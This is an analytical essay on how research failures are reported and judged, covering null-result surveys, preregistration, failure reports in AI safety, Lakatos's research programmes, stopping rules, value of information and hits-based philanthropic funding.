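The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers in late 2024 for *The state of null results*, a report by Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025). About 85 per cent said it was important to share null results. Of those who had obtained null results themselves, 68 per cent had shared them, often by talking to colleagues or presenting at a conference, but only 30 per cent had submitted them to a journal. Of those who had submitted, 58 per cent had their most recent null-result paper accepted, so only about 17 per cent of the researchers with null results had published them in a journal.

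These figures probably overstate researchers' openness, since people who care about null results were more likely to answer the survey. Springer Nature also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it owns journals that publish null results.

Among researchers who thought sharing was important but had never tried it, 69 per cent believed journals were unlikely to accept null results and 52 per cent did not know where to send them. Only 13 per cent worried about harm to their careers, though people may not like to admit to that motive. The answers suggest that many failures go unreported because researchers expect a lot of work for little reward.

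Some of the comments support this. An American physicist had to try four journals to publish one null result. Colleagues never noticed the paper and continued to describe the idea as plausible but untested. An American materials scientist, by contrast, showed that false positive results were the only reason anyone was still pursuing a method for removing sulphur from coal. Research on the method practically stopped, so hardly anybody was left to cite the paper. A committee that counts citations can therefore overlook the value of a failure report that saved other people years of work.

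Support from institutions and funders may help a little. Among researchers who knew that their institution or funder offered some support for sharing null results, 72 per cent had shared theirs, compared with 68 per cent overall. But researchers who already wanted to share may have been more likely to look for support.

### What registration changes

Researchers can also register a study without asking a journal to accept it in advance. They post a dated plan on a public website, which makes it harder to change the hypothesis unnoticed afterwards. If they never publish, others can at least find out that the study existed.

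Researchers can register a study and still not write up the results. In *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, Ensinck and Lakens followed studies registered on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research plans and data. They estimated that researchers had publicly shared only 58 per cent of them after at least four years. The reasons researchers gave most often were practical problems, such as a lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and rejection by journals. The Open Science Framework makes private registrations public after four years, which helps to some extent because other people can then learn of unpublished studies.

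A registered plan can also be too vague to hold researchers to. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* reports that plans often omit details of the method and that researchers frequently depart from their plans without telling readers. Registered reports are stricter, since reviewers examine the plan and later check that the researchers followed it. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer them.

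A registered report suits only research in which a team can state its hypothesis and method in advance, such as a drug trial. A team that spends four years on a new theory will change its questions many times and may never reach a decisive test. It could still write down at the start what it hopes to achieve and by when, so that it cannot later redefine its goal and call the project a success.

### Proposals for AI safety

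In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher proposed a register of planned experiments and a journal that would publish their results, including null ones. This could help researchers avoid repeating one another's work, and automated systems might one day combine thousands of small null results that no person would have time to read.

Scher then concluded that the register was probably not a very good idea because it faced so many difficulties. Experienced researchers would have to check that each team was competent, and they might have better things to do. The register would miss private research and would help only if most researchers used it, but writing for a journal that few people respect might not be worth the effort. He preferred two cheaper measures: well-known researchers could publicly encourage others to report null results,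 and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Such grants resemble Akcigit and Liu's payments, but would compensate researchers for their time instead of for a lost head start.

In *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), a reader asked whether a new journal for AI alignment would accept experiments on the basis of their design. An organiser thought this was a low priority because the journal would mostly publish theory, where publication bias seemed a smaller problem than in psychology. That may be true of false positives, but a mathematician who spends a year failing to prove a theorem will usually publish nothing about the attempt.

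Jess Riedel, one of the journal's managing editors, added that a single journal could not stop researchers from reporting selectively, because they could publish elsewhere if it required them to register experiments in advance. He thought the requirement would be too cumbersome for exploratory research and would suit only large, contentious questions that need a decisive experiment.

For now, AI safety researchers mostly report failures informally, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Redwood did. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, the blogger boristhebrave (2025) announced write-ups of several projects that had failed quickly during a sabbatical, limited to those that still had something to teach. An informal post takes less time than a paper and needs no editor's approval. However, readers have to judge its quality themselves, and nobody knows how many similar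 projects ended without a post.

### When is silence justified?

The time it takes to write a report is a legitimate reason to skip some. Suppose a report takes two weeks to write. Without it, each of ten other teams has a 10 per cent chance of spending 13 weeks on the same idea, and the report would stop half of those attempts. The expected saving is

10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 weeks.

The report is then worth writing, as long as the repeated attempts would have taught nobody anything. If only two other teams might try the idea, the saving drops to 1.3 weeks, and a short note makes more sense. In both cases researchers give up their own time to save someone else's, so many will write nothing unless a funder or employer pays them to.

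AI systems may make reporting failures more useful. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that when failed experiments are missing from the published record, AI research systems trained on it learn too little about what does not work. If many laboratories rely on these systems, they could all repeat the same mistake. But one clear note about a failure could also reach far more research projects than it would if only people read it.

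A more serious reason for silence is that the details might help someone build dangerous AI, which was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping its research private. A failed safety project can produce a technique that makes AI systems more capable. Even the reason for the failure can be sensitive. If a team reports that its method worked well until the team ran out of computing power, a richer company learns that the method is worth trying with more.

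Registering experiments creates risks when the results are dangerous. Scher warns that researchers should not have to publish such results just because they registered the experiment, but that others may guess why if they publish nothing. Leaving dangerous topics out of a register could also draw attention to the gaps. He suspects that this last objection is too broad, because it would also apply to any clear description of the field.

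A team can usually publish part of what it learned and withhold the rest. Other researchers mainly need to know which idea failed and how thoroughly the team tested it, while the dangerous details are more likely to be about the parts that worked. The team could leave those details out or show them only to a few trusted people. If even naming the idea would reveal too much, the team could ask an outside researcher to read the full account and publicly confirm that the reason for secrecy is sound. Without that confirmation, outsiders can't tell whether the team is keeping quiet out of caution or embarrassment.

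The time it takes to write up a failure is a weaker reason for not reporting it when the project was long. Two weeks of writing is a lot after a three-week experiment but very little after a four-year programme. A group that stays silent about a large failure should therefore be able to name a specific danger in reporting it, and should expect less credit for having helped the field.

### What a useful failure report contains

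A report can be short if it tells readers what they need to update their beliefs. Suppose a team tried and failed to build a lie detector for language models.

| Part of the report | Too vague to use | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Lie detection should be possible. | A linear probe trained on a model's lies about facts will also detect its lies about its own actions. |
| What the team tried | We tried several probes. | We trained probes on every layer of two models, using 3,000 labelled answers. |
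| How hard it tried | We made a serious effort. | Two people worked for four months. The same code caught 95 per cent of lies about facts. |
| The suspected cause | Models are complicated. | We may have had too little data, since scores were still rising when we ran out. |
| What it did not test | (Nothing) | We did not try larger models, other kinds of probe or training on lies about actions. |

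The claim in a failure report has to be narrow enough for readers to see whether their own plans depend on it. Details of what the team tried let readers look for mistakes and avoid repeating the same attempt.

Reports often leave out how hard the team tried, although readers need this to estimate the detection probability. Reporting hours and money helps, but a test on a known case, like the factual lies in the example, is better evidence. The *Registered Reports Guidelines* ask reviewers to look at such checks before accepting that the data can test a hypothesis. Sample size matters too. According to FORRT's guide to repeating earlier studies, a failure to reproduce an effect is informative only if it provides evidence that the effect is absent or much smaller than first reported, which requires a larger sample.

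The team should say how it arrived at the suspected cause, because a guess deserves less weight than a tested explanation. In the example, the team could train the probe on half the data and see how much the score drops. If the drop is large, another team with more data has a reason to try again.

The list of what the team did not test helps keep readers from abandoning related ideas, as readers of *Perceptrons* gave up on deeper networks. A team that has just failed may have a low opinion of those ideas, and it can say so as long as it labels that opinion separately from its results.

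## How can an informative failure be told from an unproductive one?

A good report helps outsiders judge a failure, but they still need criteria for what makes a failure informative. Most published criteria come from management research meant to help companies decide which failures to accept.

### Two lists of criteria

The management scholar Sim Sitkin introduced the idea of an "intelligent failure" in *Learning Through Failure* (1992). Cannon (2005), in *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)*, and McGrath (2023), in *Are you squandering your intelligent failures?*, both summarise his five criteria:

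- People planned the action carefully, so they can tell why it went wrong.
- Nobody could have known the outcome in advance.
- The scale was modest, so failure did not cause a catastrophe.
- People responded quickly and did not wait long to interpret the result.
- The domain was familiar enough for people to learn from the failure.

In McGrath's version of the last criterion, part of the lesson should be familiar enough to help other parts of the business. A research field needs both versions, because the team has to understand its own result and others have to be able to apply it.

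*Intelligent Failures vs. Costly Mistakes* (Edmondson, 2023) gives four criteria for an intelligent failure: it takes place in new territory, in pursuit of a goal, with a hypothesis behind it, and it is as small as possible.

A project can offer both "new territory" and "a familiar domain" if nobody can look up the answer but people know the area well enough to interpret the result. MIRI's private programme was in new territory, but its director could not choose between three explanations for its failure, so the area may have been too unfamiliar for people to learn much from the failure.

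Both lists mainly cover whether people took a sensible risk, not whether their failure helped anyone else. A team could meet every criterion and still keep the result secret. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* was a catastrophe, so neither list would count it as an intelligent failure, but it was informative because investigators found much that NASA needed to change.

Counting failures does not help much either. Cannon recounts that Bank of America set up branches for trying out new ideas and aimed for 30 per cent of the experiments to fail. Employees remained reluctant to experiment until managers changed a reward system that still measured routine performance. With a target like this, staff know they are allowed to fail, but they could also meet it by running careless experiments.

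### When a small test is too small

Sitkin and Edmondson both want failures to be small, but this part of their advice suits ambitious research least. Suppose a team has a new method for answering yes-or-no questions. Guessing gets 50 per cent of them right, and the method, if it works, gets 60 per cent right. The team will call the method a success only if it reaches a score that guessing would reach less than 5 per cent of the time. Before the test, people think there is a 30 per cent chance that the method works.

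| Questions in the test | Correct answers needed | Detection probability | Chance that the method is workable if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 113 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The small test needs an eighth as many questions as the large one, but failing it is almost no evidence against the method. Even if the method failed eight separate small tests, which together need as many questions as the large one, the chance that it is workable would still be about 0.12.

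Michelson's first ether experiment had the same weakness, and physicists learned far more from the larger instrument he built with Morley. It may be that some ideas can't be usefully tested on a small scale, because they yield nothing until enough people work on them.

Coordinal's founder reached a similar conclusion about money. The company's $125,000 had seemed like a lot, but more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors. The founder now suspects that a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because it keeps a team going without enough money to do what it set out to do. If the project then fails, the failure can be very weak evidence about the idea.

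Edmondson's fuller definition largely avoids this problem. *Normalizing (the Right Kind of) Experimentation* quotes the version in her book, where the failure is "as small as it can be to still provide valuable insights". In Roland Berger's interview *Amy Edmondson on how to fail intelligently*, she explained that "small" refers to the effects on safety, reputation and finances. A team can therefore put a lot of work into a test and still meet the definition, provided failure would not hurt anyone or ruin the organisation.

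The team still has to work out how small the test can be. It could choose the lowest detection probability it would accept, then find the smallest test that reaches it. In the example, a probability of 0.8 would take about 160 questions.

Some evidence suggests that small failures help companies. *Fail Often, Fail Big, and Fail Fast* (2016) covers 97 drug companies between 1980 and 2002 and treats each patent that a company allowed to lapse as a small failure. These failures were associated with fewer new patents, but later patents cited those new patents more often. The companies may have learned from their failures, or they may have become more selective about what to patent. A lapsed patent is also a loose measure of failure, and very different from the end of a research agenda.

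### New predictions and new excuses

A research agenda can fail many tests over the years while its supporters explain each failure. Imre Lakatos tried to say when this is reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought people should judge a whole "research programme", a series of theories that share a few central assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers usually keep those assumptions and change one of the less central ones. Astronomers did this when they proposed an eighth planet to save Newton's theory.

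Lakatos called a programme progressive if it meets two conditions:

- Each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival programmes do not.
- At least some of these new predictions turn out to be true.

A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions are false. Newton's programme was progressive partly because Edmond Halley used it to predict correctly when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's main example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, they devised explanations for the failed predictions.

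Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's suggestion that a known fact can count as a new prediction if the researchers did not design the programme to explain it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades, but on this view it still counted in favour of Einstein's theory, because he had been working on other problems.

When geneticists studying depression blamed a failed genome-wide study on its small sample, they implied that a larger one would succeed, and it did. Had they never collected a larger sample, their explanation would have been only an excuse. Similarly, a supporter of a candidate gene who redefines stress after each failure is patching the theory, unless the new definition correctly predicts results in data that nobody has examined yet.

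Readers can judge a postmortem by what its explanation predicts. For example, "we had too little data" predicts that more data will help, which somebody can check, while "the field wasn't ready" predicts very little.

### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, asked what anyone should do about a degenerating programme. Such programmes sometimes recover, so funders who cut them all off will end some that would have succeeded. But if researchers may carry on regardless, Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes never obliges anyone to stop. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* reports that Feyerabend called Lakatos's method "anarchism in disguise" and compared it to a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest them.

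One of Lakatos's own examples supports the objection. In 1974 the philosopher Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, compared two explanations of why average IQ scores differ between groups. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with the hereditary one. In 1987 James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents or grandparents had. Heredity could not explain such a difference, which put the environmental programme ahead.

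Lakatos replied that philosophers could judge how well a programme had done so far, but that it was not their job to tell scientists or funders what to do next. In his view, researchers could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no fuller answer in his surviving letters to Feyerabend and says the problem is still open.

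Lakatos's demand for honesty is still useful. It lets people continue with an agenda that has failed so far, provided they don't describe it as a success. But it doesn't help a funder decide whether to renew a grant.

A funder, however, only has to decide how long to pay for one project, not set a time limit that suits all of science. It can stop paying without ruling out the idea, and it can name a result that would persuade it to resume funding. Any limit will sometimes end a project that would have succeeded, but the funder can estimate how often this will happen and decide whether to accept it.

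### Five questions about a failed project

Five questions cover most of what outsiders need to know. Neither the lists of criteria nor Lakatos's distinction covers all of it. A team can answer some of the five questions before it starts.

| Question | Can the team answer it before it starts? |
|---|---|
| Did the team state its claim so that failure would count against it? | Yes, by writing the claim down |
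| Was success likely if the idea was workable? | Roughly, by estimating the detection probability |
| Does anyone know why the project failed? | No, but it can plan how to find out |
| Did the team report enough for outsiders to use? | No, but it can promise to publish |
| Did the failure give anyone good reason to decide differently? | Partly, by naming the decisions that depend on the result |

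To learn from a failure, a team needs to start with a claim that a result could contradict, such as "A probe with 20 latents will do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar requests." Hardly any result could contradict "Sparse autoencoders are promising." The team also needs a test that an unworkable idea would probably fail. Edmondson describes a telecommunications company whose trial of a new service went perfectly, but whose launch was an expensive fiasco. The company could have avoided this if the trial had resembled real operating conditions.

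People should write down their estimates of the chance of success early, because they are tempted to revise them after a failure. Supporters may decide that the test was never likely to work, while critics may decide that it was conclusive. With earlier estimates from both groups, readers could see who had changed their mind.

Edmondson's first research project shows why it matters to find the cause of a failure. As a doctoral student in the early 1990s, she predicted that hospital teams that worked well together would make fewer medication mistakes. The data from two hospitals appeared to show the opposite. In her book, Edmondson recalls wondering whether the better teams were just more willing to report their mistakes. She hired a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor her new explanation. He observed each unit for several days, then ranked the units by how openly people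 talked. His ranking matched the error rates almost perfectly.

The failure was poor evidence against her original hypothesis, because the study could not measure how many mistakes people really made. But it did provide good evidence that comparing hospitals by their recorded errors may punish those that report errors honestly.

Finding the cause of a failure can also rescue an idea. Cannon gives the example of Alimta, a cancer drug that had apparently failed a trial. Its maker, Eli Lilly, employed a mathematician to investigate failures, and the mathematician found that patients who reacted badly tended to lack folic acid. Doctors could solve the problem by giving them folic acid with the drug.

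The cause of a failure is easier to find when a project has few unknowns. NC State ERM Initiative's *Design to Embrace Failures* summarises McGrath's advice, which includes limiting a project to one major uncertainty. An ambitious project often has several, but a team can sometimes test them one at a time. Redwood's adviser thought Redwood should have done this in its filter project instead of attempting two hard goals at once.

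The last question in the table is about what people have good reason to do after a failure, so what they actually did is only a rough guide to the answer. Many readers of *Perceptrons* gave up on deeper networks, although the book's proofs gave them no good reason to. Other people ignore failures they should learn from. A team that claims to have helped its field should be able to name a decision, say who faces it, and explain why the failure matters to that decision.

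Scoring a project by its number of yes answers would be a mistake, because an excellent report cannot turn a weak test of an idea into a strong one. A project that was unlikely to succeed may also still reveal an obstacle. The search for flight 447, for example, showed how little anyone knew about the local currents.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

DARPA already asks some of these questions before it funds a research programme. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that it still uses. Reworded from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they are:

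1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people deal with the problem now, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is the new idea, and what reason is there to expect it to work?
4. Who would benefit from success, and how much would it matter to them?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will the project cost?
7. How much time does it need?
8. Which "exams" will it have to pass, halfway through and at the end?

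Asking a team to avoid jargon makes it harder to hide a vague claim. To explain current practice, the team has to name the baseline it hopes to beat. Many early studies of sparse autoencoders tested their baselines too weakly. The exams let other people check the claim.

Heilmeier asked what difference a project would make if it succeeded, but not if it failed. A funder that also wants informative failures should add, "If you fail, who will do something differently?" If the answer is "nobody", the team may need to design a stronger test or justify the project by its chance of success alone.

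An exam can also serve as a stopping rule, an agreement made in advance about what result would end the project and when. Suppose a funder supports 1,000 three-year projects, of which 300 rest on workable ideas, and each project takes an exam after one year. Workable ideas pass 90 per cent of the time and unworkable ones 30 per cent.

| Type of idea | Projects | Pass and continue | Fail and stop |
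|---|---|---|---|
| Workable | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Unworkable | 700 | 210 | 490 |

The funder stops 520 projects, and only 30 of them, or about 6 per cent, rest on workable ideas. Feyerabend would worry about those 30. The funder can save some of them by making the exam easier, but it will then spend more on ideas that don't work.

A stopping rule does little good if the team can keep repeating the test. If each project gets three independent attempts, about 460 of the 700 unworkable ideas will pass at least once, and the funder will stop only about 240 projects. The team therefore has to fix the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

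McGrath recommends something similar for businesses. She adds to Sitkin's list that the team should state its assumptions openly and be able to test them at checkpoints chosen in advance. These checkpoints also help long projects meet Sitkin's demand for a quick response, since a team with a four-year project can learn after one year that an assumption was wrong. According to the NC State ERM Initiative, she also suggests asking one team member to look for evidence that the plan is mistaken.

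Exploratory research is harder to examine because the team may not know what it will be studying in a year. The team can still forecast its progress and invite outsiders to grade it. MIRI published forecasts and grades for its public research, but no forecasts for the private programme it began in 2017. Coordinal's founder later wished the company had set clearer goals tied to milestones. Such goals would not have guaranteed success, but with them the company might have noticed earlier that it was building too much.

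### Four failures compared

The table applies the five questions to four failures. For candidate genes, it covers the large 2019 test, and for sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests.

| Question | Candidate genes | Sparse autoencoders | MIRI's 2017 programme | Coordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could failure count against the claim? | Yes | Yes | Not that outsiders could see | Only for its benchmark work |
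| Was success likely if the idea was workable? | Yes | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed |
| Does anyone know the cause? | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Can outsiders use the report? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did anyone have good reason to decide differently? | Yes | Yes, for some uses | Disputed | Disputed |

Candidate-gene research does well in the table only because it covers the 2019 test. The earlier, smaller studies would get a "no" for the chance of success, and often for the clarity of the claim too. The research agenda became an informative failure only when other people tested it properly. The same result ten years earlier would have given more people a reason to change course.

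DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes was a strong test of whether current autoencoders are better at detecting harmful requests. But, as Sam Marks objected, it was a much weaker test of whether autoencoders can find the concepts a model really uses. Someone who agrees with him can still accept DeepMind's recommendation to use linear probes for this kind of task, because it doesn't depend on why the autoencoders did worse.

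The entries for MIRI describe what outsiders know. People inside the organisation may have had a clear claim and good records, and publishing these would improve two of the entries, though perhaps not the one for the cause of the failure. MIRI's leaders changed course, but they also thought AGI might be close, so it is unclear how much the failure influenced their decision. Outsiders learned that an experienced team had lost hope in something, which gives them little help in deciding what to avoid.

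Coordinal is difficult to judge because its original aim was so broad that almost any useful tool would have counted as progress. On its page at the funding site Manifund, the company proposed to speed up research on safe AI by building tools for researchers and systems that would do some of the work. It set a clear test only near the end, when it tried to raise its benchmark scores, and that effort went well.

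Coordinal's shortage of money and staff made it a weak test of whether AI can automate safety research. But the shortage was part of the test of whether a small independent company can compete with the large ones, because most small companies have the same problem.

Coordinal's founder is now pessimistic about starting new organisations under present funding conditions. Other founders could take this as a reason not to start one, while funders could take it as a reason to give fewer companies larger, longer grants. One closure can't show which conclusion is right, since nobody knows how Coordinal would have done with enough money.

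## Was a failed project worth its cost?

A project may have been a sensible risk, given what people could have known when it began, even if its failure produced nothing useful. Whether the failure was worth its cost depends on what others did afterwards, and even an informative failure can cost more than it was worth.

### Judging a decision by its result

People tend to rate a decision higher if it turned out well, even when they know that luck decided the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. On average, the students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85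 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Afterwards, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

In another experiment, 40 people rated choices about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so they could not suspect the chooser of knowing more than they did. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when they heard that the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 when they heard that it would have won.

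Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Their ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it should not were also biased by it.

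Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of a decision's quality. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who doesn't know what odds the decision-maker faced can reasonably infer from a bad result that the odds were probably worse. Outsiders are in this position when a MIRI employee calls a failed research push the right bet without giving any figures. But once the odds are known, a decision's quality should, in the words of the psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, "depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

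Outcome bias can also lead people to change course for no good reason. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study that found basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that it was uninformative. A research group that drops a sound agenda after one unlucky experiment makes the same mistake.

### What a trial is worth before anyone runs it

The value of information is how much running a test first is expected to improve the outcome of a decision. Suppose a field can back one of two approaches. Approach A costs 100 and has a 0.3 probability of working, in which case it returns 400. Approach B brings a guaranteed net gain of 10. Without a test, the field should back A, since its expected net gain is 0.3 × 400 − 100 = 20.

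Now suppose the field can first run a trial of A with a detection probability of 0.9, and that an unworkable idea always fails.

- The trial succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The field then knows that A works, backs it and gains 300.
- The trial fails with probability 0.73. The posterior formula puts the chance that A is workable at about 0.04, so backing A would lose about 84 on average. The field backs B instead and gains 10.

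The expected gain is (0.27 × 300) + (0.73 × 10), or about 88. That is 68 more than without the trial, so the trial is worth running if it costs less than 68.

With a detection probability of 0.2, the trial succeeds only 6 per cent of the time. If it fails, A still has a 0.26 chance of being workable and an expected gain of about 2. The field does slightly better by switching to B, but the trial is worth only about 7. If each trial costs 20, only the thorough one is worth running.

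When the thorough trial fails, it saves the field about 94, because the field gains 10 from B instead of losing 84 on A, while a failure of the weak trial saves about 8. Neither failure saves anything if the people choosing between A and B never hear of it, because they back A anyway.

In this example, the trial is valuable only because it might fail. The field was going to back A, so a success would not change its decision. The trial's full value of 68 comes from the 73 per cent chance that it fails and saves the field 94.

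The opposite holds if A is unlikely to work. With a prior of 0.2, A's expected net gain is −20, so the field would choose B without any trial. The thorough trial is still worth about 52, because it might show that A works. But if A fails, the field backs B as it would have done anyway, so the failure saves nothing.

| Trial of A | Price | Worth beforehand | Saved if it fails | Good bet? | Did the failure repay its price? |
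|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 20 | 68 | 94 | Yes | Yes |
| Thorough but expensive | 80 | 68 | 94 | No | Yes |
| Weak | 20 | 7 | 8 | No | No |
| Thorough, but A is a long shot | 20 | 52 | 0 | Yes | No |

A failure saves the field very little if hardly anybody else was going to try the same approach, as in the last row. This weakens the argument that ambitious agendas are worthwhile because their failure shows others where not to look. Such an agenda may still have been a good bet, but only because success would have been so valuable. Its failure could also help in other ways, for example by exposing an obstacle to approaches that people do intend to try.

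A test that cannot change anyone's decision has no value of information, but people often approve of such tests. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5 per cent chance of a cancer that she and her doctor would treat immediately only if the chance reached 20 per cent. An X-ray would detect the cancer in 80 per cent of women who had it, but would give a false alarm in 20 per cent of those who did not. Even a positive result would raise her chance only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 per cent, so the X-ray could not change the decision. On the scale from −30 to 30, people still gave positive average ratings to a doctor who ordered it and negative ones to a doctor who did not, whether or not she turned out to have cancer. They may not have done the arithmetic. Funders who commission a pilot study should do this arithmetic to check which result would change their minds.

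### What the sum leaves out

A project's budget can understate its real cost. If a trial has a budget of 20 but occupies specialists who could have produced work worth 75 elsewhere, even the thorough trial of A is not worth running. If the donor would not otherwise have funded work in the field, the project takes no money from its rivals, though it may still take their best staff.

Delay can also make a trial less valuable. Suppose the thorough trial takes so long that A, if workable, has only a 50% chance of being ready in time to be useful. After a successful trial, A's expected gain is 0.5 × 400 − 100 = 100 instead of 300, and the trial is worth only about 14. If the trial costs 20, the field should skip it and start on A straight away. MIRI's leaders gave up their private programme partly because they feared a deadline of this kind.

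By-products can also justify part of a failed project's cost. For example, Michelson's search for the ether deserves some credit for his Nobel Prize, which he won partly for other work with the same instrument.

A failed project's by-products justify less of its cost when a cheaper project could have produced them. If the failed project cost 100 and trained ten researchers, and another project could have trained them equally well for 40, the training justifies at most 40 of the cost.

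A funder needs a comparison group to find out what would have happened without its grants. Otherwise, it might credit them with what capable people would have achieved anyway. Azoulay and Li (2020), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, recommend comparing researchers who received grants with similar researchers who did not. They cite a study of firms that applied for early-stage grants from the US Department of Energy, in which a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital.

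Any count of by-products may also come too early. Azoulay and Li give the example of a bacterium that publicly funded researchers discovered in Yellowstone's hot springs in the 1960s. Critics could easily have called the work a waste until the 1980s, when other scientists used the bacterium's heat tolerance to develop a standard method for copying DNA. But this is a hand-picked success, and a defender of any failed project could claim that its benefits are still to come.

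### When a few successes pay for many failures

Some funders don't need a failed project to produce any benefit. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described an approach it called hits-based giving. It was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, provided success would be valuable enough. For example, it would consider a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths no better than one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000.

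The funder's historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to much larger harvests in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could justify the money spent on many failures. The funder conceded that it might be remembering the successes and forgetting the failures, but thought this was a limited problem because few philanthropists had been as prominent as these.

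Azoulay and Li describe better evidence that tolerating failure can produce more hits. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biologists for five years at a time and is lenient when it first decides whether to renew. Its scientists produced more very highly cited papers than similar scientists on ordinary government grants, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited, as you would expect if lenient funding encourages people to take risks. But the scientists were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of funding, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

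A funder that practises hits-based giving can excuse any single failure by saying that most of its grants were always likely to fail, whether it chooses them well or badly. Suppose a good funder has a hit with 10 per cent of its grants and a bad one with 1 per cent, and an observer thinks a particular funder is equally likely to be good or bad. One failure lowers the chance that it is good only from 50 to 48 per cent. After 20 grants without a hit, the chance is 13 per cent, and after 50 it is below 1 per cent. People can therefore judge this kind of funder only by a large number of its grants.

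A funder can make it easier or harder to learn from a failed project. In a post about GiveWell Labs, the project from which it grew, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to be able to "recognize, document, publicly discuss, and learn from" failures. In 2016 it argued that it should not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because staff might then avoid good ideas that were hard to explain. The argument for hits-based giving, that a few large successes can make up for many failures, doesn't require a funder to document the failures or learn from them, so a funder that relies on it has less reason to look closely at what went wrong.

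The funder's current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It names some disappointments, including research on genetically modifying mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. It also requires clear goals and warns that estimates of success are more often too high than too low. If the 10 per cent chance in the earlier example is really 5 per cent, the risky grant prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one.

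### Judging the whole portfolio

Testing the hits-based argument requires comparing all the successes with all the money spent, including money spent on forgotten projects. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* suggested such a study and offered $1,500 to get it done.

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried something similar on a small scale. The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Sempere searched online for the results of 23 of its grants, worth about $804,000. Eleven had done at least as well as expected and six had done worse. He could not find enough information about the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money. Some grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so projects with little public information had not always failed.

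Even a complete count of this sort would not show whether the fund's risks were worth taking, because that depends on how valuable its biggest successes were. Sempere also kept most of his individual assessments private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks. That was considerate, but other researchers can't use those assessments to learn which approaches failed.

Governments find it harder to be judged this way, because the public hears about one failure at a time. The American energy department's loan programme lent money to Solyndra, a solar panel company that collapsed, and to the carmaker Tesla. *Embracing Intelligible Failure*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes a contributor's account of hearing officials cite the political uproar over Solyndra as a reason to fund safer projects. Yet Fortune's *Obama's energy loan program is no boondoggle after all* (2013)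 put losses such as Solyndra's at about 2 per cent of what the programme had committed. The Department of Energy's *LPO Annual Portfolio Status Report* shows that by 2023 the programme had lost $1.03 billion of the $33.3 billion it had paid out, or about 3 per cent. Borrowers still owed about $18 billion, so the losses could grow.

These loans did not pay off the way hits-based giving is meant to. Tesla repaid its $465 million loan early with about $20 million in interest, and the lender got no more than that however successful Tesla became. Because its gains are limited to interest, a lender needs most of its borrowers to repay. Any larger benefit went to the public, and the loan figures don't measure it.

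Funders can also record a project's chance of failure before they know the result. Another contributor to Issues in Science and Technology suggests asking reviewers for separate estimates of three risks: that the team is not up to the job, that the idea is technically impossible, and that nobody will want the result. An observer could then compare these estimates with the outcomes of many grants.

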